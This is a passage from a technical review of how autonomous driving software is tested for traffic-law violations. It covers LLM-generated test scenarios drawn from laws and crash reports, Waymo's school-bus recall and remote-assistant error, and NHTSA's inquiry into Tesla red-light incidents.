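Engineers who retrain a policy will want to repeat the tests it failed. The tests of Mazouni and colleagues are easy to repeat because they consist only of starting conditions, which can be used with any policy for the same task. A test from MORLOT is harder to reuse because it is a sequence of changes that depended on what the car was doing. Suppose it makes the vehicle in front brake at step 300, when the old policy was 8 metres behind. If the retrained policy drives more slowly and is 30 metres behind at that step, it will pass easily even if the defect is still there.

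Ul Haq and colleagues suggest reusing MORLOT's tables to test later versions of the driving system, but they left this for future work. The replication gives little reason to expect much from it. Nearly every row in the tables describes a state that the tester met only once, so the tables will seldom contain the next state that comes up.

Running several policies from the same starting conditions also helps identify uninformative tests. If every policy runs the light, the car may have started in a dilemma zone, and the tester should check whether any policy could have passed. A test that no policy ever fails uses up part of the testing budget without revealing anything.

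Repeating older comparisons may be harder than repeating individual tests. Giamattei and colleagues point out that LGSVL, the simulator used in the LawBreaker and DynNPC experiments, has not been maintained since 2022 and that its cloud servers no longer work. Anyone checking those results, as Giamattei and colleagues checked MORLOT's, will first have to get the simulator running.

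## Scenarios written by language models from laws and failure records

Most of the search methods described so far need a person to prepare the test, for example by writing LawBreaker's formulas or choosing the roads and traffic from which each search begins. A language model can do part of this work by reading a traffic law or a crash report and writing a scenario in a format that a simulator accepts. *TARGET* (2023) did this for traffic rules. SLaFE, a newer tool, also starts from laws, while a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology starts from crash records. In both, the model may misunderstand the text or describe an impossible scene.

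### From a red-light law to a scenario

Liu, Li and colleagues present SLaFE in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*. They selected three Chinese and seven American rules. The first, R-1, is "When the red light is on, vehicles can not cross the intersection."

SLaFE uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in two stages. In the first, the model describes the moment of the violation as a list of objects and their states, plus the forbidden action. For R-1, this means a moving ego vehicle in the junction and a red traffic light. In the second, the model fills in five fields, choosing from the values listed in each prompt. The right-hand column below is a reconstruction for R-1 based on the paper's definitions.

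| Field | What it describes | Value for R-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | what the ego vehicle is trying to do | pass the intersection |
| Violation location | where the violation happens | the intersection |
| Entity state requirement | what the road users must be doing | the ego vehicle is moving |
| Position relation | where the car is relative to that location | inside it |
| Map element requirement | which signals or markings the scene needs | a red traffic light |

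An ordinary program then builds the scenario. It picks start and end points so that the route passes through the junction, and sets the lights to their usual cycle unless the last field requires a particular colour. It also adds any pedestrians or vehicles included in the rule, though R-1 has none.

SLaFE treats a violation as driving into an area while it is restricted, an idea taken from *VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024). A junction is restricted while the light is red, so a car that brakes too late and stops inside the junction also commits a violation.

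The search scores each scenario by how much of the road within the car's reach is restricted:

score = |R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

R_D is the area the car can reach from its current position at its current speed, and R_T is the restricted area. If the car can reach 80 square metres of road, 20 of them inside the restricted junction, the score is 20/80 = 0.25. If SLaFE adds a vehicle that takes up 30 square metres of the permitted area, the score rises to 20/50 = 0.40.

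SLaFE decides where to add traffic by dividing the area around the car into a three-by-three grid and picking the cell with the most permitted road. If other vehicles block the way to the restricted area, SLaFE changes their behaviour to open a path.

When this score is 1, the car can reach only restricted road, so no policy could obey the law. Li, Dai and colleagues expect that shrinking the permitted area will leave the car "no choice but to drive into the hazardous areas", so such a violation isn't necessarily the driving system's fault. However, they also traced the violations they found to Apollo's code. In one, Apollo crossed double yellow lines to overtake because its code checked only for single solid lines, which is clearly a defect. Liu and colleagues report no such analysis for SLaFE, and they don't check whether Apollo could still have stopped at the red light.

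### Sharing scenarios between laws

The second rule, R-2, allows only vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue on yellow. A scenario for R-2 is almost the same as one for R-1. A car that drives on when the light turns yellow just before the line breaks R-2, or R-1 if the light turns red before the car reaches the line.

SLaFE uses this overlap in what Liu and colleagues call cooperative evolution. It groups similar laws and keeps a separate population of scenarios for each law. After every simulation, it also scores the scenario for the other laws in the group. If the scenario scores better for one of those laws than a scenario already in that law's population, SLaFE copies it into that population.

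Liu and colleagues compared SLaFE, which shares scenarios between laws, with a version that searched for each law separately. SLaFE found violations of all ten laws, averaging 5.5 simulations and 5.1 minutes per law. The separate searches found violations of only nine and averaged 11.7 simulations and 8.6 minutes. They missed R-4, which forbids driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it. SLaFE got the stopped vehicle it needed for R-4 from scenarios generated for the traffic-light laws.

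### Ten laws and an old version of Apollo

Liu and colleagues compared SLaFE with six other tools. Each tool had ten starting scenarios and three hours of computing time.

| Tool | Laws violated (of 10) | Time for R-1 (red light) | Time for R-2 (yellow light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaFE | 10 | 3 min 24 s | 2 min 35 s |
| VioHawk | 9 | 10 min 10 s | 3 min 19 s |
| ABLE | 3 | 13 min 32 s | 26 min 24 s |
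| LawBreaker | 2 | 33 min 53 s | 24 min 12 s |
| AutoFuzz | 1 | 12 min 58 s | not found |
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 | not found | not found |
| DriveFuzz | 0 | not found | not found |

The times for individual laws aren't comparable between tools. SLaFE works on all ten laws in turn, and Liu and colleagues count only the time since it last triggered a violation of another law. If it triggered violations of three laws after 6, 7 and 12 minutes, they would record 6, 1 and 5 minutes. The second law would appear to take one minute, although SLaFE had been working on it for seven.

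The totals are a fairer comparison. SLaFE's ten times add up to about 51 minutes, and VioHawk's nine successful searches took about 81 minutes, so SLaFE is still faster. However, the 80 seconds listed for SLaFE's quickest law is not the time that law would take if the search started from the beginning.

The weakest tools are also poor baselines because, according to Liu and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz and AutoFuzz were designed for collisions or basic rule violations. None of the six baselines is random testing, which is a serious omission after the failed replication of MORLOT's results. SLaFE needed only 5.5 simulations per law, so violations were common enough that random testing might have found many of them.

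The driving system under test was Apollo 7.0, which Baidu released in December 2021 (Gabriella, 2021, *Baidu introduces Apollo 7.0 with multiple auto robots into metaverse*). ApolloAuto's *Releases* page lists a later version, 9.0. The simulator, LGSVL 2021.2.2, is about as old as Apollo 7.0, and LG no longer maintains it. *SORA SVL*, a community project, began building a local replacement for the simulator's cloud service.

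The result therefore shows that SLaFE can find violations in an old and well-studied driving system, but not that the current Apollo runs red lights. The software's age matters less for the comparison between tools, because they all tested the same version. Some weaknesses also remain after an update. Li, Dai and colleagues found violations of nine out of ten laws in Apollo 7.0 and eight out of ten in Apollo 8.0.

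### From crash records to twenty scenarios

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Parashar and Fan removed reports with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were driving straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements.

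A report's *template* is the type of road, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. The 235 reports fall under 14 templates. In the most common, with 104 reports, both vehicles drive straight into a junction with no work zone. Only nine reports involve work zones.

Parashar and Fan could run only 20 tests, so they sorted the reports into 20 clusters and created one scenario per cluster. They represented every report as a list of numbers. Part of the list encoded the report's template, and six more numbers summarised its written description, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. They then used *k-means*, which assigns each report to the nearest of 20 centres, moves every centre to the average of its reports and repeats both steps. The clusters covered 11 of the 14 templates, and common templates received several clusters each.

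OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then turned each cluster into a scenario in three steps, each with its own instructions:

1. The *paraphrasing agent* reads the reports and writes a new description of a crash that the simulator can reproduce. It leaves out head-on collisions and crashes in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind.
2. The *scenario-design agent* converts the description into settings for the simulator, such as the map, starting positions, speeds and any cones. It also picks one of three behaviours for the other vehicle, which can drive normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake.
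3. The *fine-tuning agent* receives the smallest gap between the vehicles in the first run and adjusts the settings to reduce it. A gap below two metres counts as a collision.

None of these settings is a traffic light. In two of the 20 descriptions, the other vehicle runs a red light at a junction, so the method can test how the ego vehicle reacts to this, but not whether the ego vehicle runs a red light itself.

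### What the car-following policy did

The policy under test was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a handwritten formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. Parashar and Fan ran it in the MetaDrive simulator and report three weaknesses:

- **Early braking.** When another vehicle drove straight through a junction, the ego vehicle kept a safe distance, but it braked too early and its movement oscillated.
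- **Cones.** It reacted less to cones than to vehicles and often hit them in work zones.
- **Side collisions.** It avoided head-on crashes but collided with vehicles that moved into its path from the side.

In four of the 20 scenarios, all with cones, the gap was already below two metres in the first run. One of the four shouldn't have had a work zone according to its template, but the model added one. Fine-tuning reduced the gap in 14 of the other 16 scenarios, but only one of these became a collision, where a vehicle drifted into the ego vehicle's lane on a motorway and the gap fell from 2.08 to 0.12 metres. In the other 13, the vehicles stayed at least 3.6 metres apart.

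Parashar and Fan's example of a side collision, set at a roundabout, is harder to interpret. The recorded gap was 3.61 metres before fine-tuning and 8.01 metres afterwards, so neither run was a collision by their own two-metre limit.

The policy did brake too early, but the scenario-design agent had instructions to look for failures such as early stopping, "phantom braking" and oscillation. The designers already expected this kind of behaviour, so the finding can't be attributed to the crash records alone. Parashar and Fan also didn't compare their 20 scenarios with random or handmade ones.

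### What each source leaves out

Laws can cover behaviour that has never caused a recorded accident. One of SLaFE's rules forbids parking within 30 feet of a traffic light, a violation that might never appear in a crash database. But laws don't describe the circumstances in which a driving system is likely to break them. R-1 doesn't include a low sun or a lorry in front of the signal, so a model that adds only what the text requires will leave them out.

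Crash records contain circumstances that are easy to overlook when writing tests from the law, such as a work zone that shifts the lanes through a junction. But they cover only crashes, so a car that runs a red light on an empty road doesn't appear in them. They also mostly describe driving systems other than the one being tested, with different defects, and often describe mistakes by other road users. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) notes that many incidents involving the robotaxi company Waymo happened because human drivers hit its cars or ran red lights.

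*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) combines laws and crash reports, taking the scene from a crash report and the oracle from 11 California traffic rules. It reports that in tests of Autoware in CARLA, the scenarios consistently reproduced the violations in the original reports, including red-light running. This consistency isn't necessarily evidence of faults in Autoware. In one scenario, as in the report it is based on, a vehicle enters a T-junction because its brakes have failed. If Autoware is driving that vehicle, the violation is not evidence about Autoware's decisions.

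### How often the model misreads the text

Two researchers checked SLaFE's second stage by filling in the five fields for each of ten laws, agreeing on the correct answers and comparing them with the model's. The model's answers were correct for all ten laws, but with so few, the true error rate could be as high as 31% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

In the same check, when GPT-4o mini translated laws in one stage with one prompt, it got seven out of ten right, including R-1 but not R-2. With two stages and a single prompt for all the fields, it got only three right. Liu and colleagues conclude that describing the scene first helps, but given these results, asking for each field separately seems to matter more. They didn't test separate questions without describing the scene first.

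For the first stage, ten people with a computer-science background rated the model's descriptions. They gave lower ratings to the objects and their states because the model sometimes invented details that the law didn't specify. The study included no lawyers, and a lawyer might have objected that R-1 omits Article 38's exception for right turns on red. Because of that omission, even a perfect translation of R-1 would classify a lawful right turn on red as a violation.

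Parashar and Fan compared their finished scenarios with the templates. Three of the 20 had an error: two had the other vehicle going in the wrong direction, and one included an unwanted work zone. The written descriptions in their appendix contain more errors. In five of the 20, at least one vehicle moves differently than in the template. In one cluster, for example, both vehicles should turn left, but the description has the ego vehicle driving straight. The next step may have corrected some of these errors, since the finished scenarios matched their templates more often. In another cluster, the reports contained no useful information about the crash, so the model invented one.

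Other studies have measured similar errors:

| Source | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safa and colleagues | extract scenes from 50 crash reports | no errors in road or weather, 3% in the vehicles' behaviour, 2% in the rule broken |
| *TrafficAlign* | convert 120 written descriptions into a fixed format | 15 wrong values, nine of them the number of lanes |
| Huang and colleagues | write 55 oracles from traffic laws | 95.5% accuracy in detecting violations |
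| Jian and colleagues | identify which situations each of 310 legal provisions covers | about 81% of the situations it chose were wrong |

Safa and colleagues attribute their errors mainly to vague legal language and unclear arrows in police sketches. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), most errors concern the road layout. These can matter at a junction, because an extra lane may let the car drive around an obstacle meant to block it.

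*Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 95.5% for its oracles, which may not be enough if violations are rare. Suppose a car runs a red light in 10 of 1,000 simulations, and the oracle is wrong 4.5% of the time whether or not there is a violation. It will detect nine or ten of the real violations and report about 45 that never happened, so someone has to check every report. Even so, the oracles helped Huang and colleagues find seven previously unknown flaws in Apollo 7.0 and seven in Apollo 8.0.

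The worst result in the table is for Qwen3-8B, a small model with no extra training. Jian and colleagues found that it often assigned a provision to junctions or crosswalks just because the text mentioned traffic lights. Extra training reduced the share of wrong choices to about 24%. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) found that the best language models of the time could handle basic traffic rules but did poorly with numbers and complicated right-of-way rules. Newer and larger models may do better, but GPT-5.2 produced the contradictory crash descriptions.

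### Scenes that can't happen

A scenario can match its source and still be physically impossible. In one of Parashar and Fan's descriptions, a vehicle in the lane to the right of the ego vehicle drifts left and hits it. The description places the damage on the ego vehicle's left front corner and the other vehicle's right rear, the wrong sides for this collision. Neither Parashar and Fan nor Liu and colleagues report a separate check for physical plausibility.

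Safa and colleagues asked two people to compare 20 of their simulated scenes with the original reports. For the two road types that scored best, more than 80% of the ratings were "match". Their program also fills in facts that a report leaves out. It sets a missing speed to 10 metres per second, and if the other vehicle's direction is missing, it assumes the vehicle is oncoming because this is the most dangerous case. The simulated crash is therefore possible, but it may not be the one in the report.

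*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) surveyed researchers and engineers who test driving systems, and 76.19% of the responses described scenarios written by language models as physically or logically inaccurate. The survey was probably small, since this percentage fits 16 out of 21 responses. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that scenarios that look realistic may still be physically impossible to execute.

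*Bug2Scenario* (2026) creates new scenarios from recorded software failures and checks each one before running it. The checks reject vehicles that are off the road or overlap with the ego vehicle, and routes that no longer pass through the place where the original failure happened. After the run, the tool discards the result if the simulation was unreliable.

A red-light scenario also needs the stopping-distance check described earlier. A car that starts 15 metres from a red light at 12 m/s can be on the road, overlap with nothing and have a valid route, but with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop.

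## Red-light and school-bus violations on public roads

A stopped school bus in the United States acts like a red light that can appear anywhere on a road. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. Every state has such a law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis broke these laws repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is unusually good because school buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film the vehicles that pass them.

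### Reports from Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus, and halted briefly (The Independent, *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*, 2025). According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it then crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and turned left around it. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

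School districts had recorded more cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's district had six, the first in May, and that videos show the car crossing a double yellow line in at least three. The Austin district counted 19 between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one of these, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

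The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when students board and leave buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused to pause service at those times.

### The software change behind the recall

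Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It owns all of them and had already updated their software, so none had to go to a workshop. The company explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect to the regulator.

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the driving system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a violation could happen as follows:

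1. The car stops or slows down for a school bus with its red lights flashing.
2. The new prediction method leads the software to conclude that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The feature for priority vehicles makes the car move on.
4. The car passes the bus while the lights are still flashing or the stop arm is still out.

In the older vocabulary of fault, error and failure, the fault is in the changed prediction method, the error is the conclusion that the car is in the way, and the failure is driving on. The feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so reviewers who examined only that feature would probably have missed the problem.

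Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, although Waymo doesn't name the city. In October, its engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The fix gives staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of the way.

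This explanation can't cover every case. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames, so some of the early incidents probably had another cause. Waymo also links only 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 incidents, although not every incident leads to a citation.

### Tests that could have revealed it

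Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 14 million miles in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, so ordinary test driving would be a slow way to find the fault. In a simulator, every run can start with a stopped school bus. If the car illegally passes one bus in a hundred, 300 randomly varied runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one violation, so testers wouldn't need a guided search to find a fault that common. The recall report doesn't include the number of school bus encounters, so the actual failure rate per bus is unknown.

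The length of each run matters too. A test that ends once the car has stopped for the bus would have passed the faulty release. The bus has to keep its lights on for a minute or so while the simulator varies the traffic around it, including vehicles that the car might appear to block. The oracle has to keep checking after the car stops. A formula in LawBreaker's style could do this:

G( the car's front bumper draws level with the bus → the bus's signals are off )

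Checking the school bus's lights when the car draws level with it avoids counting a violation against a car that was already alongside when the lights came on. The stopping-distance calculation from the traffic-light tests is hardly necessary for the cars that had already stopped, because they could have stayed where they were.

A language model could generate the basic school-bus scene from the law, as SLaFE does for red lights. The law covers the bus, its lights and its stop arm, but not a car that moves to avoid blocking someone, so a search over the other vehicles would have to add that car. Parashar and Fan's method, which starts from crash reports, couldn't have produced the scenario, because none of these violations caused a collision.

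Differential testing seems to require the least effort. Testers could have run the releases from before and after 20 August through the same bus scenarios and compared the results. If Waymo is right that the behaviour appeared only with the new release, the two releases should have behaved differently in some of those scenarios.

In the recall report, Waymo writes that it installed the fix "following successful validation", but doesn't say whether the validation used simulation, which scenarios it covered or how many runs it took. Waymo also doesn't explain why its tests of the August release missed the problem.

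### Violations after the fix

Five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). Waymo was still installing the updates for much of that month, so some of these cars may not have had them yet. But on 1 December, two weeks after the installation was complete, a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief.

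By 23 January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query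 is not a finding that the fix failed.

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises the filing.

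Austin's own figures suggest an improvement, at least at first. The district counted 19 incidents in roughly the first three months of the school year, about three every two weeks, and four more in the nine weeks to 23 January, which included the holidays. At most nine of its 23 incidents could have happened after 17 November, so NHTSA's majority must come from later incidents or from records other than the district's.

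Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the violations stopped, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. Waymo's first known event in September 2025 did not lead to a citation.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

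The November fix dealt with cars that moved to make way for another vehicle. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that passed a school bus for a different reason on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h). It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the left-hand eastbound lane.

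1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The driving system sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the right-hand eastbound lane.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

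Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed.

The car passed a bus with active signals, so the run contains a functional fault under the definition used for STARLA, regardless of who caused it. The defect behind the fault is harder to find, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car did well up to the fifth step, stopping and staying stopped while others drove on. The assistant then answered a simple question incorrectly. The NTSB's account doesn't cover what the assistant could see, so a poor or delayed picture may have contributed to the error, as may the sight of four cars passing the bus. The account also doesn't establish how the driving system had classified the bus's signals.

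The most important defect still seems to be the connection between the driving system and the assistant, whatever the reason for the wrong answer. One wrong answer from one person was apparently enough to set a correctly stopped car in motion. People who answer such questions all day will sometimes be wrong, and engineers can plan for that.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a single "No" should count. Suppose the car's cameras indicate a 90% probability that the signals are on, and an assistant answers wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

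0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

Driving on is then the better choice only if passing the bus illegally is less than about 5.4 times as bad as waiting for no reason. It is surely far worse than that, since a child may be crossing. If a second assistant also answers "No", and their mistakes are independent, the probability drops to about 0.4%. But two people watching the same video may well make the same mistake.

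A driving system that always overruled the assistant would make remote help pointless and might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm. A reasonable compromise is to let one "Yes" keep the car waiting, but require further confirmation for a "No" that contradicts the cameras.

### Testing the car and the assistant together

If testers simulate an assistant who is always right, the system will pass every test of this kind. They have to include wrong and missing answers as well:

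| Bus's signals | Assistant's answer | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| on | "Yes" | stay stopped |
| on | "No" | stay stopped, or ask for confirmation |
| on | none | stay stopped |
| off | "No" | drive on |
| off | "Yes" | wait, then ask again |

The second row is the Austin event. None of the search tools described earlier can vary an assistant's answers, but adding this ability would be simple. MORLOT's tester chooses an action at every step of a run, so "answer No" and "delay the answer" could be added to its actions. Choosing at each step suits this problem because the question arises only after the car has stopped. Testers could also skip the search and force a "No" in every bus scenario, much as Yuan and Kurdahi inject faults into sensors.

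These tests would need to include the driving system's real procedure for requesting help. A test of the driving policy alone would end before the fault, with the car waiting correctly behind its stop position. The tests would also need scenes that make the system uncertain enough to request help, such as one where another vehicle partly hides the bus's lights.

As with traffic lights, the oracle has to get the state of the school bus's signals from the simulator. The Austin event shows that one person's answer isn't reliable enough.

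The remote assistants need testing too. A company could show them recordings of stopped buses, some with active signals and some without, under the time pressure and video quality of normal work. If they judged 300 recordings without a mistake, their true error rate could still be as high as 1%. School Bus Fleet describes the Austin event in its report on a Senate investigation into how companies use remote assistants.

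### Waymo's reply on its safety record

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its crash figures. It claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and a twelvefold reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. NPR cites the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and says that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

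These figures help show how dangerous the cars are overall, but they don't measure whether the cars obey the law. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in them, so Waymo's cars could crash far less than people do and still handle school buses badly. A collision check is a poor oracle for red lights for the same reason.

Waymo also told Fox Business that after the November updates its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers, but it published no rates with this claim. The January event shows that human drivers are a low standard here, since five of them passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

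Waymo also argues that the risk was limited because its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, and that the cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was present. In one Austin case, however, a student was still in the road. Detecting a pedestrian also helps only if the car can stop in time, and a child who steps out from behind a bus may leave it very little room.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, automated-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating once it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Crash figures can't answer this question. He points out that Waymo had options short of a complete halt during school bus hours, such as putting safety drivers in the cars.

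### Tesla's supervised software at red lights

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, this one into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) sets out the reasons for the investigation. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, essentially every Tesla with the software, and concerns two main types of violation: entering junctions on red and moving into oncoming lanes.

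The opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about red lights. Some described a car that didn't stop or didn't stay stopped, and others described a display that showed the wrong signal. The agency also had six reports of crashes, four with injuries, in which a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of the six, the car stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red.

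By 3 December, the number of reports had grown, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows:

| Type of report | 7 October | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports from the manufacturer | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

These counts cover all types of violation, and several reports can concern the same event. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most drivers who stop their car in time will never file a complaint. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of miles driven with FSD on, which would at least provide a denominator.

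Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to answer NHTSA, but the regulator extended the deadline to 23 February (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). At that point the red-light case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. NHTSA has moved a separate investigation, into FSD's performance in poor visibility, to the next stage, an engineering analysis.

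### How much time the driver has

Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, but it is examining whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that drivers have no warning or too little time to supervise it properly.

A driver may have less than a second to notice that the car isn't slowing down for a red light and decide to take over. Suppose the car approaches at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and would normally brake at 3 m/s². It should start braking about 67 metres before the line. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 53 metres. The car covers the distance between these two points, about 13 metres, in two-thirds of a second. A cautious driver can brake earlier, but would then often interrupt a car that was about to stop by itself.

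A car that sets off from a standstill gives the driver even less time. If it starts three metres behind the line and accelerates at 2 m/s², the driver must be braking at 6 m/s² within 1.5 seconds to stop it before the line. With the same one-second reaction, that leaves half a second to notice that the car is moving. If it starts one metre behind the line, the driver must be braking within 0.9 seconds, which is too soon for someone who takes a second to react.

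A supervising driver changes who is responsible for a violation, but not whether the software made a mistake. If the driver brakes in time, the recording shows a lawful stop even though the software is still faulty. Testers should therefore first run the software without a simulated driver to see whether it would enter the intersection on red. They can then repeat the failed runs with simulated drivers who react after one, two or three seconds, to measure how often supervision would have prevented the violation.

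### Reproducing the Tesla violations in a simulator

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to conclude that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A repair at one junction is weak evidence that the software handles similar junctions correctly, particularly if the cause was a mistake in how it reads signals.

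A tester could copy the Joppa junction and vary the position of the lights, the lanes they apply to, the time of day and the other traffic. MAP-Elites would suit this because it keeps failures that differ in chosen measurements instead of many repeats of the same one. The time since the car stopped would be a useful measurement because it would separate cars that never brake from those that stop and set off again.

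LawBreaker's red-light formula would catch the cars that stopped near the line and set off again, but its experiments mostly tested Apollo's planning, so they were unlikely to reveal a misread signal. A test of FSD would need realistic camera images and the software's own perception. Crash reports like those Parashar and Fan used could supply the six collisions but not the red-light complaints in which nobody crashed, and the simulator settings in that study didn't include traffic lights.

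NHTSA's information request also requires Tesla to describe every test, analysis and simulation related to these violations, including planned ones, with the methods, pass criteria and results. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the software classified the traffic lights, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and the car's planned actions.

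Such a timeline would help a tester choose how to reproduce the fault. If the software classified a red light as green, the tester has to recreate the camera input. If it recognised the red light but planned to drive on, a simulator that supplies the correct colour may be enough.
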